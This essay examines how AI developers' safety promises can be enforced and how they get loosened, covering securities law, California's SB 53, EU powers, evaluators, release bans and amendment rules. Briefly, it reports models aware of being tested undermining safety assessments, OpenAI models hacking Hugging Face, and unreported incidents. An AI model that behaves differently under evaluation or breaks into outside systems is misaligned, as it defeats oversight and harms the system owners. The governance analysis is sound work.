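Once a company sells shares to the public, its statements about safety can also mislead investors. The main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, makes it illegal "to make any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling a security (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The rule also prohibits omitting a fact that investors need to avoid being misled. Private investors can sue, often as a class, so enforcement doesn't depend on one official deciding to act.

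They have to clear several hurdles. Cooley's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026), by a law firm that advises technology companies, finds courts applying familiar doctrines to claims about AI:

- Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, such as a claim to take safety seriously.
- Materiality requires that the fact would matter to a reasonable investor.
- Scienter means that the company intended to deceive, or at least was reckless about the truth.
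- Safe harbours protect many forecasts, provided the company warns investors what could go wrong.

Cases about self-driving cars illustrate the difficulty. Alston & Bird (2025) recount that a federal court in California dismissed investors' claims that Tesla had exaggerated what its cars could do without a driver's intervention. The investors had no specific facts from the time showing that the technology couldn't do what Tesla said, and the court found a confidential witness's account of what staff knew too vague. In a case against General Motors, a court in Michigan held that investors couldn't sue over a subsidiary's description of its cars as "safer than a human driver".

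Investors suing an AI developer might have better evidence because companies produce frameworks, risk reports and incident reports under the new state laws, and lawyers can compare these with what the companies tell investors. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) warns that a mismatch could expose a company under both the AI laws and securities or consumer law. A published framework that promises a particular test is also harder to dismiss as puffery than a slogan about safety. Even so, a company that sincerely makes a promise and later breaks it hasn't necessarily lied. Investors would have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it still claimed to be following the promise after it had stopped.

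An initial public offering makes a company easier to sue, because people who bought shares in the offering can recover losses caused by a material untruth in the registration statement without proving intent. Congress also excluded initial offerings from the statutory safe harbour for forecasts. Anthropic therefore had unusually good reasons to be careful about what it told investors in the autumn of 2026.

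### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI progress might outpace its ability to evaluate new models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft, in which Anthropic also said that models' awareness of being tested significantly limited its ability to assess their safety. Anthropic wrote in the same draft that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is inherent to remaining at the frontier, and that new models drive its revenue.

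These warnings protect Anthropic whichever way it decides. If it releases a model with weak safeguards and the shares fall, it can say it warned investors this might happen. If it holds a model back and loses sales, it can point to its warnings that safety measures could slow the company down.

The published extracts contain less about changes to Anthropic's safety policy. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) examines the filing's mentions of regulation and safety but quotes no passage on amending the Responsible Scaling Policy. Elsewhere, Anthropic has described that policy as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". An investor who knew this would struggle to claim that a later amendment was deceptive, particularly since the company had published every earlier one.

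Securities law seems to make companies disclose information that other rules don't. Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic's lawyers may have worried about calling a risk hypothetical when the company believed it had already occurred, since some American courts have treated such warnings as misleading.

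The information goes to investors, however, who want to know about anything that could affect the share price. Quietly relaxing a limit may raise a company's profits for years before it causes any harm. Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's pension funds, is an exception. According to Daily Sabah, he asked Anthropic to postpone its offering until it had dealt with concerns about safety and security. Anthropic went ahead. The funds had about $7 million of their $330 billion in assets exposed to the company.

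### The fine in the breach test

The company in the earlier example gains $500 million from a breach and has a one in two chance of losing $200 million on top of any fine. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the expected loss is

0.5 × ($1 million + $200 million) = $100.5 million

which is about a fifth of the gain. Without any fine, it would be $100 million. The Act's penalty therefore deters only a company whose gain happens to fall in the narrow range between those two figures.

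Even if the state caught and punished every breach, the company would lose $201 million and still come out almost $300 million ahead. Restoring the $10 million maximum from the earlier bill instead would bring the expected loss to just $105 million. Adding New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation to California's would bring it to $102 million.

The attorney general could try to count many violations. If a court treated each day of a year-long release as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $365 million and the expected loss $282.5 million, still less than the gain. The expected loss would equal the gain only at 800 violations, with a maximum penalty of $800 million. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, and because it requires penalties to reflect the severity of the violation, a court might be wary of counting so many.

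The other laws could add more. Suppose news of the breach takes 2%, or $10 billion, off the value of a listed developer worth $500 billion. If shareholders who bought while relying on false statements suffered a tenth of that loss, and had a 10% chance of recovering it in full, the company's expected liability would rise by $100 million. That would double the deterrent but still leave a breach profitable. An FTC order would make far more difference. With a potential penalty like Facebook's $5 billion and the same chance of punishment as before, the expected loss would be $2.6 billion. Even with a 10% chance, the expected loss would be $520 million, just enough to deter the breach.

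These figures leave out motives other than money, and most executives don't want a court to find that they broke the law. A court's finding might also persuade customers that a breach was real when a campaign group's complaint would not. The fine matters much less than how customers, staff and investors react to the breach.

### Lowering the line first

Under all these laws, a company can loosen its limit and then comply with the looser one. SB 53's 30-day period might even let a company publish the change after releasing the model that prompted it. A court could hold that the old text binds the company until the new text is published, but the Act doesn't clearly settle this. Anthropic's own promise to publish a new version by the day it takes effect is stricter.

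In a 2004 privacy case, the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, but rented it to marketers anyway. It then revised its policy to allow this and applied the new version to data it had already collected. The company agreed not to apply such changes retroactively without customers' consent and to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. On this view, a company may change its promises for the future, but not for information people gave it under the old ones. An AI developer that weakens a threshold before a launch is changing its promise for the future, so the same reasoning does little to help customers.

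A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI added its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Companies have a decent reason to use two documents, since a company that faces a penalty for missing every goal will set easier ones. But readers can't assume that California will enforce a firm promise in the better-known policy. The FTC Act and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply, but neither would make the company keep the promise.

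Legal risk can weaken companies' promises across the board. According to Lansing, Anthropic told investors that regulators had used its disclosures as a basis for stricter requirements than less transparent competitors faced, and could continue to do so. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise less, and in vaguer terms. xAI's departure from its limit on lying was easy to spot because the limit was a number, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise the next company not to use one.

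Defenders of disclosure laws reply that a company faces consequences for lowering a limit when it has to do so in public. Before SB 53, readers sometimes had to find changes for themselves, as with the promise Anthropic dropped in March 2025. Now a company must clearly publish and justify material changes to its legally required framework. If it claims, for example, that new research made a test obsolete, but internal emails show that managers wanted to meet a launch date, the attorney general could sue over the misleading explanation, and investors might too.

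This reply has some merit, because a false reason is easier to disprove than a claim about a vague threshold. Having to publish an explanation could also help employees who oppose a change, since someone has to sign off on the explanation and may not want to approve a dubious one. But SB 53 does not require good reasons. A company could write that a competitor has released a similar model and that it no longer wishes to wait, and if that were true, it would have met its duty under the law.

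In the earlier example, a company that could change its policy alone and immediately kept the full gain of $500 million, so disclosure works only if the company would lose more than that through criticism, resignations and departing customers. Anthropic's experience suggests the loss may be much smaller. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and nine months later it was a listed company. The case shows that a company can publicly withdraw a major promise and prosper, but not that disclosure never deters, because Anthropic might have lost more if it had dropped the commitment a week before releasing a model that would have triggered it.

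A duty written into the statute itself would be harder to escape. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. OpenAI may have hoped to bind its competitors too, and it had a reputation to repair because its own models had just hacked Hugging Face. But if California adopted the proposal, no developer could remove those duties by editing its own framework.

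## Outside authority to stop a release

Courts usually enforce a duty in a statute only after someone has broken it. To keep a dangerous model from the public, someone outside the company has to be able to act before the launch, or very soon after it. An outside body might have any of four powers:

- It can test a model, which means the developer has to give it access.
- It can demand reports, such as test results before a launch or an account of an accident.
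- It can delay a release until it has finished its work.
- It can forbid a release, or order the developer to withdraw a model already on sale.

Testing and reporting produce evidence but leave the decision with the company. A delay gives an outside body time to use that evidence, but the delay eventually ends. If a company has seen the same evidence as everyone else and still wants to release the model, only an outside body with the power to forbid the release can stop it.

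### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving an outside body all of this. It puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such risk. These companies must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' weights, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

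Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter. The Code is voluntary, and a company can show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

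The chapter's fourth commitment, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk, judge whether a model meets them, and not proceed if they find the risk unacceptable. They must also justify the criteria, define measurable levels of risk and allow a safety margin. This is a firmer promise to stop than most companies' own frameworks contain, but the developer still sets the limit and judges whether its model has reached it.

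According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must send a report on each model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting the model on the market. The office doesn't have to approve the report, so a company can send it and then launch the model.

The European Commission gained stronger powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to demand information, obtain access to models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can also bring in independent experts to test a model on its behalf, according to a recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page.

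The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of its other duties. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, a company would gain $500 million from a breach and lose $200 million on top of any fine. With the maximum European fine, the breach stops paying once the chance of punishment exceeds

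500 / (1,500 + 200) ≈ 29%

With California's $1 million fine, it always pays.

Article 93 also says that the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision. For example, a company might promise to withhold a model until its filters pass a stated test. Once the promise was binding, the Commission could enforce the limit the company had written, and the company could no longer drop it by editing a web page.

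The Commission's powers have gaps. It will usually act after a launch, which is too late to recall open weights. The Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The powers are only a few months old, so nobody knows how readily the Commission would pull a model that millions of Europeans use at work.

A regulator's power to recall a model is also of little use if companies don't tell it about incidents. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. LawAI thinks part of the reason may be uncertainty about what companies must report, which depends on how one reads the definition of a serious incident.

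### Evaluators who cannot say no

Outside the EU, most evaluators test models because the developer lets them. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the American CAISI, have examined several leading models before release, beginning with joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Neither can block a launch, so they can only tell the company what they found. The company often has good reason to listen, because free expert testing is useful and officials will remember if they warned it about a model.

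Making the tests compulsory would not alone change this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, commented on a proposed federal framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before each release. Under the framework, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could launch anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It also questioned a plan to build a private industry of assessors from nothing, because there are only about five frontier developers and the government might assess their models faster and more independently.

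Private evaluators have gained more access to the companies. In his September essay, Amodei promised to let outsiders work at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI matched the promise. His reason was that Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. An evaluator who can read internal messages and talk to the red-teamers can find out what a report omits.

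*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* welcomes what the companies have done but finds that in practice neither gives evaluators fully employee-like access, because both have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that models are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them. Even an evaluator working inside the company may therefore not know what to test for.

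Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. American bank examiners also work on site and read internal documents, but their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, restrict its dividends or remove its managers. An evaluator at an AI company can't stop a launch. It can object, publish whatever its agreement with the company allows, or leave, and its warning could do a lot of damage to the company's reputation.

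The Code of Practice also requires signatories to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. These evaluators can't veto a release either. Of the outside bodies that now examine frontier models in Europe and the United States, only the Commission can order a developer to withdraw one because of the risks it poses in general.

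### Models on other companies' computers

TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a UK parliamentary committee in October 2026 what they would do if a British intelligence agency or the AI Security Institute warned them that a model was dangerous. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company would look into the warning at once and could halt the model's training or deployment if it controlled the model. Lord Booth Smith, representing Anthropic, said the company would withdraw a model from the market if an agency gave it convincing evidence.

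These assurances are welcome, but Anthropic would decide what counts as convincing. Both men added that their companies could not always switch a model off. Cloud providers and other firms also offer the models, on infrastructure that the developers don't fully control. Duff Gordon said OpenAI doesn't always control a model when somebody else makes it available.

This complicates the earlier distinction between hosted and open-weight models, because a hosted model can be recalled, but perhaps only by the host. If a government orders only the developer to withdraw a model, the model could keep running on a partner's servers while lawyers read the contract. A government could deal with this fairly easily by addressing its order to every company that serves the model, or by requiring developers to include a right of immediate shutdown in their hosting contracts, but it would have to plan for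 this before an emergency.

### Two release bans that failed

American legislators have twice tried to put a red line on release into law. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. It barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers also had to be able to shut a model down completely while it was under their control. The attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation and to impose penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

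Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by cost and size. He said this might give the public a false sense of security about smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress from California had opposed the bill.

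Newsom was right that a model's size is a crude measure of danger. But a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That was not necessarily inconsistent, because a rough threshold does less harm in a law that mainly requires companies to publish documents. Still, his signing SB 53 suggests that the ban and its penalties mattered more to the earlier bill's fate than how it measured models.

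In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they greatly narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. It argued that the science was too young for officials to prescribe precautions, and that companies should instead face liability if their own precautions failed. Legislators adopted much of what it asked for, and Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. By June 2026 the company had changed its mind, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for giving government the power to stop or discourage a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

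New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban, but Governor Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed it. She presented the amended law as building on California's framework, so that two large technology states would share one benchmark. Companies that operate in both states can reasonably ask for a common standard, but California's law has no release ban, so matching it meant dropping New York's.

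It isn't clear how well either ban would have worked. "Unreasonable risk" is about as vague as the thresholds in companies' own frameworks, and the developer would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. Without a body to license models, the state would have had to learn of a planned release and persuade a judge to block it in time. However, no developer could have amended either ban, and that is the hardest condition for company policies to meet.

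Some advocates wanted more than a ban that courts would enforce. Weeks before the veto, Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, argued that government safety institutes must be prepared to prohibit unsafe systems, and that an impact assessment has consequences only if it can end in a "no go". They cited American agencies' bans on lawn darts and powdered surgical gloves, but those products had been on sale for years, so the bans are a precedent for recalls more than for stopping a launch. They also cited environmental impact assessments as routinely leading to refusals, but the main US federal statute lets an agency document serious damage and approve the project anyway. An AI law that copied that statute would lead to few refusals.

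### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published an essay calling for limits on the whole industry. Amodei's is the more specific. He proposes five principles for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

1. Companies must assess a model's risks when they begin training it and when their staff begin to use it, as well as before its public release. They must disclose serious incidents.
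2. A government agency, or private bodies it has authorised, must test and audit models. If a model poses a risk that society can't accept, the authorities can block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Companies must admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's.
4. After a large jump in ability, a company must wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. The agency can extend the wait.
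5. A model that reaches a given level of ability must meet matching standards of safety and security. If it doesn't, the authorities can block its training or deployment.

The proposal therefore includes all four powers, and it extends them to models the public never sees. *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a newsletter post by a former Goldman Sachs analyst (Parekh, 2026), describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Parekh thinks this is the essay's most far-reaching idea and the one that got the least attention. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He had earlier considered capping the computing power companies use for research, but now prefers thresholds based on models' abilities because they reward a company for making its models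 safer.

Amodei has been moving towards this for some time. According to The Decoder, the framework Anthropic published in June already proposed that companies hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a system rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Amodei presents Anthropic's delay in pretraining as a first step towards these principles, but the delay is still voluntary.

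A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

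They do suggest a common yardstick called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability a model gave to the word that actually came next at position i, its perplexity over N words is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct next word a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Real models predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same. An outsider with access to the model's probabilities could check its perplexity in an afternoon, and people would have little room to argue about what the figure meant.

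However, perplexity is a questionable measure of how dangerous a model is. Developers often use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at acting on its own, and this needn't improve how well it predicts text. A developer near a limit would also want a worse score, and could easily get one. OpenAI seems to recognise part of the problem, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. That is a much better criterion, but applying it requires the kind of judgement that a numerical limit was meant to avoid.

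Amodei's thresholds have the same problem. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, notes that Amodei concedes the measures of capability are still in development. Desai argues that nobody can enforce a block on models above a threshold until those measures exist. He is right about the fifth principle, but the second could start sooner if the law simply prohibited releasing a model before an authorised tester had approved it.

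Others think both proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. None of these proposals is close to becoming federal law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Parekh notes that a bill still needs the signature of a president who opposes such limits.

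### Slow regulators and captured ones

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, calls the idea of government approval a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues. In August 2026 remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts that models would line up for tests and "slow us down horribly", and notes that the agencies for medicines and aircraft take years to approve new products.

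This objection is serious because the US Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard new drug in about ten months, and an AI developer might replace its model twice in that time. The queue Sacks fears and the ineffective deadline that worried the Institute for Security and Technology both come from a shortage of testers, and the rule for what happens when time runs out determines whom that shortage harms.

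Suppose five developers each produce six new models a year, and a team of testers needs four weeks per model. An agency with two teams can test 26 of the 30 models. If developers may launch when the deadline passes, four models a year reach the public without a finished test. If they have to wait, the backlog grows by eight weeks a year, and by the end of the third year a new model could wait nearly six months. A third team would raise capacity to 39 models and largely solve the problem under either rule. If a team costs $10 million a year, that is far less than the $500 million a single early release is worth in the earlier example. These figures are invented, and good testers are hard to hire on government pay, but slow testing looks more like a budget problem than a fixed property of regulators.

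Sacks also expects "pure regulatory capture", in which the largest companies shape the rules and use the cost of complying to keep smaller competitors out. Desai similarly suspects that American developers under pressure from cheaper Chinese models want barriers they can define themselves. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) raise the worry about capture from the other political direction. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, they warn against industry-written rules that are too weak to change anything and displace stronger ones. Their example is a Washington state facial recognition law that passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional, although many advocates had wanted to ban police from using the technology.

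Sacks fears rules that are too expensive, while Brennan and her colleagues fear rules that cost almost nothing, so they can't both be right about any one law. Amodei's proposal partly answers Sacks by applying only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups, and partly answers Brennan and her colleagues by leaving states free to pass stricter laws. But it would be odd to let companies design the release authority that will regulate them, however sincere they are. Who appoints the testers, who pays them and who can hire them afterwards will matter at least as much as the text of the statute.

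### Rivals abroad

A national authority can hold back its own country's developers but not, in general, foreign ones. Sacks says, "China's gonna win if we do this." If American companies waited months for approval while Chinese companies did not, the most dangerous models might eventually come from countries outside the authority's jurisdiction. Foreign open-weight models are especially hard to control, because Americans could download one that no American company would have been allowed to publish.

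Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones to some extent. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and may steal weights or algorithms, so weaker American models would give them less to copy. The argument is plausible as long as China is behind. It doesn't cover what happens once a Chinese developer catches up, and slowing American developers would make that happen sooner, even if by less than the length of the delay.

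How much a country loses also depends on whether its authority delays release or training. If the authority holds up a release for a month while the developer's research continues, the company loses a month of sales, but the country's technical lead hardly changes. Delays to training reduce the lead, and they add up from one model to the next. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, which suggests that the United States could keep its lead through many release delays but only a few long training delays. The objection is therefore much stronger against Amodei's licence to train than against a power over release.

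In China, companies that offer generative AI services to the public have to file them with the authorities, who can keep a service off the market. The reviews mostly concern prohibited content, and they don't stop a company from publishing weights for the rest of the world, but they show that a government can control releases without destroying its AI industry.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An authority with the power to stop a release may also delegate the checks to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft type before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. By late 2016 it had delegated most of the certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing.

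The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots asking for it. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and the safety assessment they used described the weaker version. MCAS also relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

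In its September 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy as well as weak oversight by the FAA. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure. These engineers had a duty to the public but worked for a company with a launch schedule to meet.

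An AI authority would be tempted to delegate for the same reason, since the developers employ most of the people who understand the models. Europe's arrangement already resembles delegation, because the AI Office starts from a report in which the company assesses its own model against its own criteria. Delegation can work, and the FAA relied on it for decades while flying became much safer. It failed with MCAS because the agency delegated the review of a new and powerful feature and then didn't learn that it had changed. An AI authority could let companies run routine benchmarks while testing the novel and most dangerous abilities itself, and require them to report any change to a model after its tests.

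The case also shows how much a regulator can do by withholding permission. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than China and the EU, and kept it out of service in the United States for 20 months. Boeing's direct costs were roughly $20 billion, and few penalties in AI law come close to that. But after the first crash, the FAA had ordered new instructions for pilots and left the aircraft in service, even though its own analysis predicted more accidents if the software wasn't fixed.

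### When the government wants fewer limits

All of this assumes that the government wants more caution than the company does, but in early 2026 the US Department of War wanted less than Anthropic did. Their contract limited use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued, not unreasonably, that elected governments and their commanders should decide how to defend the country, rather than a supplier. Anthropic answered that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible.

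The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. His department threatened to cancel the contract, to invoke a Cold War statute that lets the government direct private production, and to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department applied the label. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, and said that this agreement also excluded domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

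Anthropic sued in two courts in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered the case. Anthropic had kept both limits but lost the contract. It could work with civilian agencies but remained shut out of the department's business. Both rulings were provisional, and neither settled how far a government may punish a developer for keeping a limit.

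Although the dispute was not about a release, the government that tried to remove the two limits would also run an American release authority. An administration with the power to block a model could require a company to drop a safeguard the military disliked before approving its next launch, and it might never have to put that condition in writing. Making the authority independent of the president would help, but Brennan and her colleagues note that the administration dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress designed to be independent.

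A legislature could reduce the danger by allowing the agency to refuse a release or require stronger safeguards, but never to order a company to release a model or weaken a protection. The agency would also have to publish its reasons and defend them in court. Amodei has similarly called for a defined administrative process. Such a statute would not have saved Anthropic's contract, since a customer can always take its business elsewhere, but it would stop the government from using model approval as another threat.

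## Rules that make a red line hard to change

Fines and recall orders apply to a developer that breaks a limit, but not to one that first loosens the limit and then follows the looser version. Preventing that requires an amendment rule that specifies who may change a limit, how fast and with whose consent. A company could soon adopt some amendment rules by contract, while others need a statute or a treaty.

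### How a wait and a veto combine

As before, seeking a change is not worthwhile if its cost, A, exceeds qG′, the chance of consent times the gain that remains after any wait. In an invented example, trying to loosen a limit costs a developer $50 million in reputation, and succeeding gains it $500 million from an earlier launch. A 90-day wait cuts that gain to $100 million because competitors have similar models on sale by then, and an outside body consents to 30% of such requests.

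| Rule | q | G′ | Expected gain (qG′) | After the $50 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $500 million | $500 million | +$450 million |
| 90-day wait | 100% | $100 million | $100 million | +$50 million |
| Outside consent | 30% | $500 million | $150 million | +$100 million |
| Both | 30% | $100 million | $30 million | −$20 million |

With no rule, the developer changes the red line. A waiting period alone doesn't prevent this, and an outside body alone doesn't stop the developer from asking for the change. With both in place, the developer expects to lose more than it gains from the change.

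This result depends on the procedure. If the developer can ask in private and loses reputation only when it announces an approved change, asking is worth 0.3 × ($100 million − $50 million), or $15 million. Requests therefore have to be public from the start. The developer might also ask again after a refusal. If the second request costs nothing extra, the change would still bring the same gain, and the body decides afresh, the chance of consent across both requests rises to 1 − 0.7² = 51%. The expected gain is then $51 million, slightly more than the $50 million loss of reputation, so asking becomes worthwhile again. Barring repeat requests for a year would prevent this.

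### Notice and outside consent

A notice period gives staff, customers and legislators time to object before a change takes effect. It is easy to administer, since a regulator could just keep a public register of when each developer filed its new text. California's SB 53 instead requires developers to publish a change within 30 days after making it.

A developer can defeat a notice period by planning ahead, because it often knows roughly when it will launch a model and can give notice while the model is still training, losing no time. In the example, the gain would stay at $500 million, and asking for a looser limit would be profitable even with the outside body in place. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying a looser limit only to models whose training began after the notice period ended, but that would also delay honest corrections until the next generation of models.

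The body that gives consent could be a government agency, a panel of evaluators or a trust like Anthropic's, although the company's board currently only has to consult that trust. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes an independent body with statutory authority to set standards for all developers, and compares this with stress tests for banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed the recession scenarios for their own stress tests. After a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve supplied the scenarios, so a bank with a bad result could no longer choose a milder one. Banks could still use their own models to estimate the effects.

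Rules imposed from outside a company can also be loosened. In 2018 Congress exempted many mid-sized banks from the strictest requirements, as the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank had asked. The bank failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the lighter standards had made supervision less effective.

A developer could also try to influence who sits on the outside body, or give it one-sided evidence against the old limit. Or it could keep the text but reinterpret it, as the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex, so the body would need the power to rule on disputed interpretations as well as on new wording.

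### One-way rules and expiry dates

British online gambling sites must lower a customer's deposit limit as soon as the customer asks, but must wait at least 24 hours before raising it. A similar one-way rule for AI developers would let a company tighten a limit at once but require approval to loosen it.

Under the US Clean Water Act, when a factory renews its permit to discharge waste into a river, the permitting agency generally can't make the new permit less strict than the old one. There are exceptions for technical mistakes and for new information that would have justified a looser limit from the beginning, but a revised test method doesn't count as new information. AI developers could reasonably ask for more flexibility when test methods change, since their tests are far less mature than water pollution tests.

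Loosening can be hard to define. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause and added regular risk reports, and a company could present such a combination of changes as stricter overall. The body that approves changes would have to judge each clause separately.

A one-way rule may also discourage companies from tightening their limits. In 2026 Anthropic widened its definition of automated research, and it might have hesitated if it had needed permission to narrow the definition again. One solution is to let a company adopt a stricter limit as a trial that ends after a year unless the company makes it permanent. The company would have to label the limit as a trial from the start, so it couldn't later claim that an inconvenient limit had been temporary.

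An expiry date forces a developer to review a limit that it might otherwise keep long after the limit stopped making sense. If the limit lapses on that date, a developer that dislikes it can escape it by dragging out the review. Delay gains the developer nothing if the old limit stays in force until the outside body approves a new one. A stricter version would bar releases above the threshold until the review was finished. That would give the developer a strong reason to finish on time, but also to rush, so the outside body should have to publish its evidence for the new limit.

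### Deposits and contracts

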